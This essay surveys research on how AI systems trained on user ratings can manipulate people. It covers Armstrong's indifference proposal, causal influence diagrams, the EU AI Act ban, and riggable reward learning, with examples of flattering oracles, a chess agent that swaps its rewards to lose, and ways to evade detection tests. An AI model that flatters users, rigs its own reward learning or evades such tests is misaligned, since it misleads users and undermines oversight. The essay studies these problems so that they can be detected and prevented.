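Stuart Armstrong developed this view in 2020 through a series of scenarios about Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported the launch of five nuclear missiles towards the Soviet Union. Petrov had orders to pass the report to his superiors, which could easily have led to nuclear war, but he disobeyed.

Most of the scenarios keep Petrov's decision fixed and vary what other people know about it. Knowing now what he decided doesn't make his decision less free, and it would be odd if knowing it in advance did. The case becomes less comfortable when an observer also knows what causes the decision, such as that Petrov will keep quiet if he eats eggs for breakfast. If someone then gives him eggs for that reason, it looks like manipulation, even though nothing has changed inside Petrov and somebody had to decide what he ate that morning.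 In the last scenario, Petrov must keep quiet or die. Armstrong calls this coercion, which he considers easier to define because it narrows a person's options.

Armstrong concludes that knowledge alone doesn't turn an action into manipulation. An AI that serves eggs without knowing what they will do isn't manipulating Petrov, and finding out alone doesn't change that. It would also be foolish to protect people by keeping AI systems ignorant. Armstrong therefore proposes that avoiding manipulation requires a form of *indifference*. The AI should know how its actions affect people's decisions but give that influence no weight when choosing what to do.

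He left the exact definition open, but the notation for ratings suggests one. An oracle that maximises its rating picks the answer with the highest V(y; θ1(y)), so it can gain by changing the user. An indifferent oracle ranks the candidate answers by V(y; θ̄), where θ̄ is an evaluative state that stays the same whichever answer it gives. Even if it predicts θ1(y) perfectly, the prediction doesn't affect its choice. Harms's penalty for changing people's values gives an oracle a reason to keep the user's values where they would have been, whereas an indifferent oracle has no reason either to change them or to preserve them. It will therefore give a useful answer even if that answer happens to change what the user cares about.

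The choice of θ̄ matters a lot, though. Suppose θ̄ is θ0, the user's state before reading. The user who believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime would have rated "not prime" as wrong, so this oracle would tell them that the number is prime. An oracle that ignores all its effects on the user also ignores the effect of a proof. It needs a different target, such as the truth of its answers, or a θ̄ that already includes correct beliefs about the question.

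Knowing the effect of an action can also create a responsibility to take it into account. Someone who gives a child a weapon that looks like a water pistol but fires a chemical round is responsible for any deaths, even though the child chose to pull the trigger. Similarly, an oracle that can tell that a sentence will lead a diabetic to stop taking insulin ought to consider that when choosing its answer. Designers could try to make the oracle indifferent only to approval, so that it ignores ratings but still considers harm. But the harm here comes through the user's decision to act on the answer, which is itself a kind of evaluation, so the two would be hard to separate.

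Some people would approve of the cook, since an AI with good values should presumably serve eggs if doing so prevents a nuclear war. Armstrong agrees about that case, but he wants some protection from manipulation for its own sake. He also thinks some safety proposals need that protection, including those that rely on people correcting an AI or teaching it what they want.

The cook could also tell Petrov what the eggs will do, and Petrov could then eat them or ask for porridge. Disclosure would help with answer (b) too, since a user who knows that the oracle picked the most pleasing fact will wonder what it left out. Disclosure helps less when the system can predict the effects of its words far better than it can explain them.

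### The route from answer to reward

Training can give a system reasons to depart from indifference, and researchers look for these reasons with *causal influence diagrams*. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews the method. A diagram has decision nodes for the system's choices, utility nodes for what the system is trained to maximise, and structure nodes for other important variables. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second.

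For an oracle trained on ratings, the diagram contains this path:

answer → evaluative state → rating → reward

A second arrow runs straight from the answer to the rating, because the rating also depends on what the answer contains.

A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over anything on a path from its decision to its utility, since changing that thing is a way to change the reward. The user's evaluative state is on such a path when an oracle learns from ratings made after reading, so any such oracle has an incentive to influence the user, even if each conversation lasts only one step. Carroll and colleagues point out that this incentive grows as systems become more persuasive, because it depends on how easily the system can change people.

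The diagram doesn't separate good influence from bad, since the factorisation gets its perfect rating along the same path as the flattery. Designers could replace the evaluative state with separate nodes for beliefs, standards, trust and mood, then allow some paths and block others. But a person's beliefs and preferences may not separate cleanly, and an AI may not represent people in those terms at all. Its planning might then influence a mind without looking like planning to do so. When Carroll and colleagues wrote, nobody had applied these diagrams to language models.

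### Incentives without manipulation, and the reverse

Carroll and colleagues treat incentives as one of four axes along which definitions of manipulation vary. The others are intent, harm, and covertness, which is how unaware the person is of the influence.

An incentive to influence people isn't sufficient for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it. The system may have too little data, training or capacity, or it may learn a different strategy that works fairly well. An incentive isn't necessary either. A network with random weights could produce highly manipulative text by chance, although this is extremely unlikely. More realistically, a language model could learn manipulation by imitating novels and internet text, without any reward for influencing its readers. Carroll and colleagues still expect a significant portion of learned manipulation to come from training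 incentives, so changing those incentives is worthwhile whether or not manipulation is defined in terms of them.

Most people worry about manipulation because of harm, but including harm in the definition makes it depend on disputed values. One definition in the review counts an action as harming a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. To apply this, someone has to choose a baseline and decide which outcomes are better. Some apparent manipulation also looks beneficial. Making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations, partly because changing the default takes effort. Some people see this as a helpful nudge, while others think it harms people by bypassing their deliberation.

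Intent would separate a system that flatters by accident from one that flatters as a strategy. Many learning systems try out unusual actions during training. If one of these actions happened to be covert, harmful and well rewarded, a definition that used only the other three axes would count it as manipulation, even though the system doesn't consistently behave this way. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They don't claim that such a system has a mind, and they don't think its intent would excuse its designers.

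It is less clear what a manipulator must intend. The review contrasts definitions that require an intention to manipulate with the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that human manipulators need not be aware of any such intention, as long as they have an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. An oracle that maximises ratings, and can get them equally well by informing or flattering users, would fit Baron's description well.

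### Tests of intent

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner propose a causal test. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, a system intended an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected nothing else to do better. "Better" here depends on the system's own model of the world and its own utility function. Henry Ashton, one of the authors of the review, takes inspiration from criminal law. On his most basic definition, a system intends a result through an action if:

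- it has alternative actions;
- it is capable of observing when the result occurs;
- it foresees that the action will cause the result;
- the result benefits it.

Ashton's definition easily attributes intent to an oracle trained on ratings. Suppose the oracle would give the factorisation whatever anyone thought of it, but also predicts the perfect rating. The definition implies that it intends to win the user's approval, because it has alternatives, will observe the rating and benefits from it. This treats a welcome side effect as an aim, whereas indifference depends on distinguishing the two.

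Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test has a different limitation. If one oracle values usefulness and another values ratings, both might still rank the commuting fact first and therefore intend to state it. An investigator could tell them apart only by finding out what each one values, and language models don't contain a readable list of their values. Carroll and colleagues hope that interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, will eventually help.

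Investigators can also change the circumstances and see whether the system's behaviour changes. Carroll and colleagues draw this idea from Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. If a system adapts in ways that maintain or increase its influence over a person, that suggests planning.

To test this with the job offers, an investigator could keep the facts the same and vary the user's tastes. Suppose commuting costs determine which offer is better for every user. If the oracle mentions those costs to someone who hates driving but talks about the office gym to someone who loves exercise, it is probably choosing reasons for their appeal to the user. One answer isn't enough to show this, so the investigator needs many answers or a copy of the system to experiment on. The system may also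 behave differently if it can recognise the test.

### Explaining the behaviour without a mind

The philosophers Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson avoid the problem of detecting intentions by defining manipulation without them, in *Manipulative Machines* and more briefly in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*. The simplest definition of this kind would be too broad, because it would count any influence on people's desires that bypasses their rational decision-making as manipulation. In one of their examples, a person triggers a sudden desire in Daniel to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. The influence bypasses Daniel's reasoning, but the person hasn't manipulated him.

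Pepp and colleagues exclude such cases by saying that a behaviour or feature manipulates people only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence them in that way. An accidental streak of mud could trigger a feeling like Daniel's, but it fails this condition because it isn't there to stir up memories. It would meet the condition if someone had put it there to remind him, or if some process kept producing streaks of mud because they stirred up memories in people like him.

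Training on ratings makes well-rated responses more likely. OpenAI thought that user feedback had probably amplified the flattery in its GPT-4o update. If so, the flattery occurred partly because it pleased people, whether or not the model planned it. Similarly, a flower's colour exists partly because it attracts bees, although the flower has no intentions.

Developers may find this condition easier to check than intent, because they can retrain a system without the suspected reward and see whether the behaviour disappears. Imitation is a harder case, because a model that copies compliments from the internet isn't responding to their effect on its own users, but people may have written those compliments because they work.

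The condition alone can't define manipulation, because good answers satisfy it too. An oracle trained on ratings produces sound proofs partly because they convince people, and people rate convincing answers highly. This account distinguishes the flattery from the proof by its other requirement, that the influence bypass the user's reasoning.

### A teacher who does not care what the pupil thinks

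In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes considers an AI that gives us relevant information but has no preference about what we end up wanting. He thinks this idea has merit and fits people's intuitions about manipulation well, but he rejects it because it would interfere with explanation. He thinks the most important use of very capable AI will be to work out true and important things about the world and explain them to people. He wants it to behave like a "disagreeable nerd" who notices where we are confused and plans how to clear up the confusion.

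Byrnes argues that the kind of brain-like AI he studies can't explain something new and unintuitive unless it cares whether the listener ends up understanding it. Caring about this means optimising for a change in the listener's beliefs, and people's beliefs are entangled with their desires. He expects an AI without that aim to be incomprehensible and unhelpful.

Carroll and colleagues give a more everyday example, a system that chooses the order of maths exercises. Its designers built it to change what students believe, so it has an incentive to do so, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive.

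This objection holds against an oracle that is indifferent to everything about the user, but it doesn't show that a good teacher must care about approval. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that an AI could aim for people to fully understand the evidence and arguments it has found, without trying to lead them to any particular conclusion. If it discovered powerful evidence that an AI system has dangerous goals, it would make sure that its readers understood the argument. If they understood it and still dismissed it because of a prior bias, the AI would not look for a way around the bias.

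In the diagram, the reward would now depend on a different part of the user's state, with a path running from the answer to the user's understanding and then to a test score. The test might ask the user to restate an argument, identify its weakest step and apply it to a new case. The oracle would get full marks if the user did all this, even if they still disagreed. With the factorisation, the oracle would succeed once the user could check the multiplication, whether or not they were pleased with the answer.

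Helping readers understand an answer can be hard to separate from getting them to agree with it. Anyone who fully understands the multiplication will accept that the number isn't prime, which is harmless. But on a contested question, a system that judged its readers' understanding might treat their disagreement as confusion and keep arguing. It would also have to choose which evidence to explain, so a reader could pass every test of understanding after seeing a one-sided set of arguments.

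Another commenter thinks an AI should mostly influence people only on the questions they have asked it, and should ignore what their new beliefs might lead to. Suppose the AI is helping a company write rules for how its AI systems should behave. It could explain the relevant considerations but not slant them to get the rules it preferred. If it thought the default choice might turn out badly, it should leave a note explaining why. The commenter accepts that this would give up some of what Byrnes wants but expects it to keep a great deal.

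Both replies need a list of the parts of the user that the oracle may try to change. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues instead specify a *delicate state*, the parts that the system should have no incentive to change. Carroll and colleagues, who review this work, ask how anyone would decide what belongs in it. If the oracle teaches, the delicate state has to exclude the user's beliefs about the subject and should probably include their mood. It is harder to decide whether to include trust, because a good explanation should earn some.

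### Objective or effect in European law

Regulators face the same question under the European Union's AI Act. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting how a person or group behaves. The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

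The words "or the effect" seem to make motives irrelevant, but "purposefully" seems to make them relevant again. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret "purposefully" as covering techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. On this reading, no human intent is required, and the aim may be the system's own. A system might learn such techniques from examples in its training data, a point for which the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues' review, or because they are a way to game reinforcement learning from human feedback. In both cases, the ban can apply even if nobody wanted the system to learn them.

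The European Commission excludes "merely incidental" manipulative behaviour from the ban, as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. This resembles Pepp and colleagues' condition, since the ban can cover behaviour that a system learned because it works on people, but not an isolated accident. Unlike Pepp and colleagues, the Commission also includes techniques that a system merely copied from its training data.

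The reference to effects extends the ban to providers who meant well. In one of the Commission's examples, a company intends its chatbot to support a healthy lifestyle, but the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban still applies if the company could reasonably expect some users to follow this advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack, and took no suitable precautions.

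Consent can count against calling a system manipulative. The Commission does not regard a language-learning system that uses subliminal techniques as manipulative if users are told about them and freely agree. Telling Petrov about the eggs would serve a similar purpose.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act but left the ban on manipulation in place. It added prohibitions on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. These are due to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*. The Commission's guidelines predate the amendment, and Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that they are non-binding. Breaches of Article 5 can lead to fines of up to €35 million or, for companies,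 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Partly because the fines are so high, the Commission thinks authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly.

### The job offers by motive

An indifferent oracle could give answer (a), because the cost of commuting is a good reason to mention the commute whatever the user will think of the answer. It would not choose as the oracle in (b) did, because that oracle picked its fact to get a higher rating. No baseline could distinguish these two cases. Answer (c) also counts as manipulation if the oracle chose the compliment for its effect. If the oracle had copied the compliment from a careers website, a test of intent would not count the answer as manipulation, even though the user would still end up caring less about salary.

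Pepp and colleagues would probably judge (b) differently. The oracle did mention the fact because of its appeal, but the user then reasons well from something true and relevant. The compliment in (c) is more likely to bypass the user's reasoning, so it can meet both requirements. Article 5(1)(a) probably covers none of the three. The facts in (a) and (b) help the user make an informed decision, and if those facts also hold in (c), the flattered user takes the job that leaves them better off, so they suffer no significant harm.

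The verdict on (a) is open to doubt because training on ratings rewards (a) and (b) equally. An oracle trained this way may mention commuting partly because similar facts have pleased people before. If any such influence counts as manipulation, most of the oracle's best answers are suspect. A more lenient test is whether the oracle would have given a less relevant fact if that fact were likely to get a higher rating. The description of (b) implies that its oracle fails this test, but a user who sees only one answer cannot run the test.

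## Testing whose aims the final judgment follows

An investigator who can't find out why a system chose its answers can still examine its users' final judgments. If those judgments vary with the system's aims, and hardly at all with what the users wanted, the system has probably manipulated its users. This makes manipulation a pattern in judgments across many cases, including hypothetical ones in which the same user has different tastes or a different adviser.

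*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots that adapt to their users, describes manipulation similarly. Influence can be acceptable when it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room to refuse. It becomes a problem when the objectives of the system or its designer displace the user's interests. Researchers who detect influence therefore also have to work out whose interests it served before they can call it manipulation. Interests are hard to measure, so the tests below examine what the final judgment depends on.

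### Fanatics, yes-men and blue shoes

In 2016, Armstrong proposed an early test in *Optimisation in manipulating humans*. He considers an AI whose task is to satisfy human preferences. Drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda can give people almost any values, so changing the preferences may be easier for the AI than satisfying them.

Suppose the AI can score 10 by satisfying one set of values and 1 by satisfying another. It does best by getting the person to adopt the first set. Now add 20 points to every outcome under the second set. If the AI could not affect the person's values, this would not change its behaviour, because all its options would gain equally. But an AI that can affect them will now push the person toward the second set, where it scores 21. The person's final values therefore depend on an arbitrary detail of how somebody wrote the AI's goal.

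Armstrong suggests checking whether the final human values depend sensitively on the AI's initial values, as they do in a manipulable process but not in an honest one.

He also explains how an AI could get around the test. The test works if the AI can only turn people into fanatics for whichever values suit it, since AIs with different goals would produce different fanatics. But the AI could instead turn people into yes-men, who agree to anything it suggests. Yes-men are useful to an AI with almost any goal, so AIs with very different goals would leave people in the same state, and the test would not detect the manipulation.

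Another test, from a comment on Armstrong's 2020 essay *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, does detect yes-men. The commenter imagines asking an AI for help buying shoes. If they would end up with blue shoes whatever they had wanted at the start, the AI is probably manipulating them. A better assistant would add to their knowledge and let their choice depend on their preferences. A yes-man fails this test because he ends up agreeing with the AI whatever he wanted before.

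Someone replied that the shop might stock only blue shoes. An assistant could then truthfully tell every customer that blue was the only choice, and everyone who bought shoes would buy blue ones. How can the test distinguish this from manipulation?

Part of the answer is to look at more of the customer's options. If the stock really is all blue, a customer who hates blue can leave, so the decision to buy still depends on taste. An assistant who could sell blue shoes even to that customer would look much more suspicious. It also matters whether the judgment should depend on the user. For example, everyone who checks the factorisation of 2^67 − 1 reaches the same conclusion, whatever they had hoped. But the pattern of sales would look the same if the assistant were lying about the stock, so someone still has to check what is in stock.

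Another commenter objected that the test relies on people's ability to imagine what they would have done with other preferences. A manipulator could interfere with that ability too, so that its victims never noticed anything odd. The person who gave the shoe example replied that the test was only their best current way of thinking about manipulation and wasn't meant to withstand unlimited efforts to defeat it. Such a test is good enough as a shopper's rule of thumb but not as a training objective, because training searches for behaviour that scores well on the test, even when the test is flawed.

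### Learning a goal while acting on it

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn the idea into mathematics. They study an agent that has to find out what its goal is while it is already pursuing it. The agent takes actions and receives observations, and h is the complete history of both. A *reward-learning process*, ρ, is a rule that looks at the history and gives a probability to each possible reward function R:

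P(R | h, ρ)

This definition is deliberately broad. *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's guide to the paper, gives the example of an AI that has to learn whether humans prefer cake or death. The AI could work out which of the two is easier to deliver, write that word on the ground, and treat it as the answer. This counts as a reward-learning process too, so the definition needs extra conditions to exclude it.

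The stronger condition is that the process should discover something that was already true. Let μ be the environment, meaning everything that determines how the world will respond to the agent. A process is *uninfluenceable* if some rule η assigns reward functions to environments and the agent only has to work out which environment it is in:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h)

The agent's actions can still affect how quickly it learns, but they can't affect what there is to learn.

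Let e(h) be the probability-weighted average of the reward functions that the process might settle on after history h. A process meets the weaker condition, and is called *unriggable*, if the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever policy the agent follows, both at the start and from any later point. The agent then can't, on average, push the result in a direction it prefers.

A hidden coin shows the difference between learning and rigging. Suppose heads means an agent should pursue one goal and tails means another. If the agent looks at the coin, it becomes certain of one goal or the other, with equal chances. If it doesn't look, it continues to give each goal a probability of one half. The average probability of each goal is one half in both cases, so choosing whether to look doesn't rig the process. Turning the coin to heads would change that average, so a process that allows this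 is riggable.

A process can resist rigging and still learn the wrong thing, while one that aims at the right thing and sounds careful can be riggable. Armstrong imagines an AI that can ask one of two guards whether to deliver cake or death, knowing that one guard always lies and the other always tells the truth. If it immediately asks a guard at random and accepts the reply, it is learning in the formal sense, even though the guard may be lying. A more careful AI might first find out which guard is honest and then ask that one. But if it is almost sure who the honest guard is, expects to hear "cake", and would find death easier to deliver, it can put off asking forever or force the guard to say "death".

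### A child asks for career advice

The paper's main example is a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever goal that parent recommends. Banking is the easier goal, so adopting it yields a reward of 10, while adopting medicine yields 1. Whether the child can manipulate this process depends on what the parents are likely to say.

| What the child believes about the parents | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Type of process |
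|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the right career is a fact about the family and the child can discover it by asking either of them.

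If all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the averages are the same as before, but no such fact exists. Suppose there were one, and consider the world where the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the child is certain that banking is the right career. The child could be in this world or the one where both parents would say banker, so banking must be right in both. If the child instead asks the father and hears "doctor", the same reasoning shows that medicine is right in the first world, which contradicts banking being the right career there.

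When the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. The child asks the mother and gets 10 instead of 1.

Rigging can also be wasteful. Suppose asking the mother loses the child one point, whichever career the child then adopts. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. But asking the father would have been better for both of the goals the child was supposedly choosing between, becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never does it, and that any riggable process would lead to it if someone swapped in suitable reward functions and left the structure of the process unchanged.

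### A chess player who tries to lose

Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess game. On heads, it plays white and is rewarded if white wins, and on tails, it plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins.

The probability that the agent will end up wanting white to win is 50% whether or not it makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one, and this reverses what the designers wanted.

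An average can stay the same while every individual result changes. In a comment on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), Ryan Carey guesses that an uninfluenceable process is like a medical treatment that has no effect on any patient, while an unriggable process is like one whose effects average out to zero. A drug that helped half its patients and harmed the other half equally would have an average effect of zero.

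### How far the two properties coincide

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent that is only discovering facts can't expect its investigation to favor one result. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one that gives the same probabilities of observations and the same average reward function after every history. The construction may need a larger set of possible environments, including some that are impossible in practice.

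In *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong explains the theorem with a ghost that has its own opinion about the career of the child, who is now a robot. After the robot chooses which parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. The robot can't distinguish this from the case where all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, since it hears "banker" half the time whichever parent it asks. But there is now a fact for the robot to discover, which is the ghost's opinion.

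The difference appears when the robot learns something new. Without a ghost, the robot may learn from the mother's diary that she favors banking. This gives it a reason to ask her rather than the father, so the process becomes riggable. If there is a ghost and the robot finds its diary, the robot changes its expectations about both parents equally. Armstrong concludes that an unriggable but influenceable process is unstable, because true information tends to make it riggable.

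But the theorem does not repair such a process. The uninfluenceable version has the same average reward function as the original after every history, so it leads to the same best behaviour. Rewriting the chess example in this form would leave the agent with the same incentive to lose. Designers need the process to depend on the right facts, and they can't work out from the mathematics which facts those are.

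### What someone would have said

The paper offers a general way to make a learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone will write down and put in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write one itself. If we instead specify the reward function that would have been in the envelope had we never switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing its own, because its note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there. The same method works for any learning process. The designer chooses a default policy, and the agent's goal becomes whatever it would have learned by following that policy. The system's actions then can't change its goal, whereas indifference leaves a system able to steer people but gives it no reason to.

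Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid of 12 squares. An agent could walk to the father, who was one square away, or to the mother, who was two squares away in the other direction. It could also collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. An agent that asked nobody treated both careers as equally likely to be its goal. The default policy was to ask the mother, so the researchers counted her answer as correct and scored both agents by it. They ran the training 1,000 times for each set-up.

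| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learned to do | Its true reward | Reward of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

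When the mother would say banker, the standard agent wasted time going to hear an answer it could already predict, because the prediction alone did not settle its goal. When both parents would say doctor, it avoided asking, an option it valued at 4.9 because it still assigned a 50% chance to being a banker. The counterfactual agent knew what the mother would have said and went directly to the stethoscope.

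These results show that the problems arise in practice for a simple learning algorithm, but the size of the gap depends partly on the researchers' choice of default. If the default had been to ask the father, the agent that asked him would have been right every time. The method protects the default from interference but gives no reason to think the default is a good one.

Armstrong and colleagues also say that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers who want to avoid rigging must therefore decide many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

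### Applying the test to an oracle

The paper doesn't work through the case of an oracle, so the following extends its setup to one. The oracle's action is its answer, y, and the observation is the user's evaluation after reading it. The process learns what the user wants. The environment includes the user, particularly how they would respond to each possible answer. Two possible answers to the same question correspond to the two parents.

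One of Armstrong's examples is close to this. In *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a bot controls access to the secret parts of a forum and is rewarded for admitting users who have the right to enter, which it tests by asking for a password. Armstrong and colleagues note that such an algorithm has an incentive to tell users the password while asking for it. A correct reply is then no evidence that the user has the right to enter, just as a high rating is little evidence of an answer's quality if the answer flattered the reader.

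The translation depends on what the process is supposed to learn. If it learns the rating itself, almost every useful answer rigs the process, because a proof or a relevant fact raises the expected rating compared with saying nothing. The test works better if the process learns what the user cares about, since most factual answers should not change that. This again requires some way to separate people's values from their beliefs.

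Defining the goal too simply causes the opposite problem. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines an agent whose reward is always how much its human teacher smiles. The agent never learns anything about its goal, so the process is trivially unriggable and uninfluenceable. Yet the agent could get more reward by injecting the teacher with a drug that makes people smile. Similarly, an oracle with the fixed goal of getting high ratings passes the formal test but still has an incentive to flatter. The commenter thinks the mathematics needs further constraints that separate the teacher's mind from the rest of the environment. For an oracle, this means checking whether the answer changed what the rating is supposed to measure.

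### When nobody knows what the user would have thought

Suppose 100 people each have two job offers. An oracle can give them a plain answer or a flattering one, and afterwards each person says whether salary is still their main concern. If 50 would say yes after the plain answer but only 20 after the flattering one, the flattery is pushing people in one direction, away from salary. Developers can detect this by giving each answer to a random half of a large group, without knowing what any individual would otherwise have said. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on affirming chatbots made this kind of comparison.

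Now suppose the flattery makes 15 people stop putting salary first and makes 15 others start. After either answer, 50 people would say that salary is their main concern. The experiment would show no difference, although the answer people get determines whether 30 of them put salary first. Nobody can observe the same person after both answers, so the results look the same as if the flattery had affected no one.

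An oracle that can predict how each user will react could exploit this. Suppose people are easier to satisfy when they don't put salary first. The oracle could flatter only the 15 people who would then stop putting salary first, and give everyone else the plain answer. Now 65 people don't put salary first, compared with 50 if everyone gets the same answer, whichever it is. The oracle's information about its users has the same effect as the mother's diary. A trial comparing the two answers would not detect this, so developers would have to compare people whose answers the oracle chooses with a group that always gets the plain answer.

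Even that experiment would measure only the average effect. To say whether the oracle manipulated a particular user, someone has to estimate what that user would have wanted after a different answer, or after none. The counterfactual repair requires the same estimate. In the simulated world, the researchers could stipulate what the mother would say, but there is no record of what a real user would have said in those other cases.

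The test can also miss an oracle that changes people's beliefs but not their values. Such an oracle might choose which truths to reveal so that people's decisions serve its aims, a strategy economists study as Bayesian persuasion.

### The job offers by dependence

If the process learns the user's rating, the formal test can't distinguish between the three answers about the job offers, since all of them raise the rating equally. If the process learns what the user wants from a job, only (c) fails the test, because only the compliment changes how much the user cares about salary.

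The blue-shoes test also counts against (c), at least if the compliment would win over users with very different priorities. It doesn't count against (a), since a user who cared only about prestige could learn about the downsides of commuting and still take the better-paid job. Surprisingly, it also counts little against (b), because an oracle that picks facts to please each user produces judgments that depend heavily on what the user originally wanted.

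Armstrong's 2016 test can separate (a) from (b) if an investigator can vary the oracle's aims and looks at users' decisions as well as their values. If the oracle in (a) would report the decisive fact whatever it stood to gain, changing its aims would not change the user's decision. The oracle in (b) chose its fact to raise its rating, so with another aim it might have chosen a fact that favored the other job. The choice of fact can decide which job the user takes when the considerations are closely balanced. But if the cost of commuting outweighs everything else, a user who learns of it will probably make the same choice whatever else the oracle mentions.

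## Examining how the answer affects the user's reasoning

Philosophers who write about manipulation mostly look for it in how words affect the way a person thinks, feels and decides. On this view, someone could judge a single answer without knowing the system's aims or what the user would otherwise have thought, by asking whether the user rates the answer more highly because of the reasons it gives or because of something else.

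An answer can get a high rating in many other ways. Flattery can leave the user in a mood to agree. Smooth prose can make a weak claim seem true. The answer can sound certain about something doubtful, or be so long that the user gets tired and stops checking. Philosophers' definitions differ on which of these count as manipulation.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; substantially revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) begins with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do something she doesn't plan to do. Giving her reasons hasn't worked, so he might charm her, exaggerate, nag, make her feel guilty, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. People could reasonably call any of these tactics manipulation. Noggle sorts most theories of what these tactics have in common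 into three rough families.

Some theories hold that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as well as people imagine. But Tonya keeps reasoning throughout, so a strict version of this view would cover none of Irving's tactics. A looser version, which counts every non-rational influence, covers too much, including frightening pictures of what smoking does, moral appeals to imagine yourself in someone else's place, and dressing up for a job interview. A defender could reply that some appeals to emotion are rational, but would then have to say which ones, which is close to the original question.

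Other theories treat manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, an inappropriate emotion or a misplaced focus of attention, as Iago does to Othello. These theories don't account for nagging, because a teenager can pester a parent for a new phone without saying anything false or hiding what they want.

Nagging fits better with theories of manipulation as pressure, which makes refusing worse for the person but stops short of coercion. For example, a patient might take a drug mainly because the doctor would be upset otherwise. But a conjuror's misdirection puts no pressure on anyone, and most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one of several forms of manipulation.

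In 2021, Zachary Kenton and colleagues joined the families of definitions with an "or" for AI systems that use language. The philosopher Michael Klenk objects to this in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024). A combined definition risks including every case that any of its parts wrongly counts as manipulation. Designers also can't tell from it what to fix, since a disclaimer might help against hidden influence but do nothing about pressure.

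Noggle proposes that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty mental state (trickery) or an action against one's better judgment (pressure). The second type could include mistakes caused by fatigue. A user who is tired of reading may click "helpful" on the sixth page of an answer, despite knowing they should check its sources, and may not believe anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgment.

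### Four definitions applied to an answer

Allen Wood thinks manipulation subverts the ways of choosing that a person would endorse on critical reflection. By this account, the test is whether the user's reasoning meets their own standards. Few people would endorse choosing a job because an adviser praised them, so flattery counts as manipulation by this test. Trusting a confident expert is harder to classify, because many people would endorse it only when the expert's confidence matches what they know.

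Anne Barnhill, who gives one of the trickery accounts, defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals for such states, in ways that are typically or probably against the person's interests. Examples of such states include a belief held more firmly than the evidence warrants and unearned pride. Philosophers disagree about whether the manipulator must regard the resulting state as faulty or whether it must actually be faulty, and Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on this. Actual fault is easier to assess for an oracle, because an investigator can compare an answer's confidence with the evidence without finding out what the system believes.

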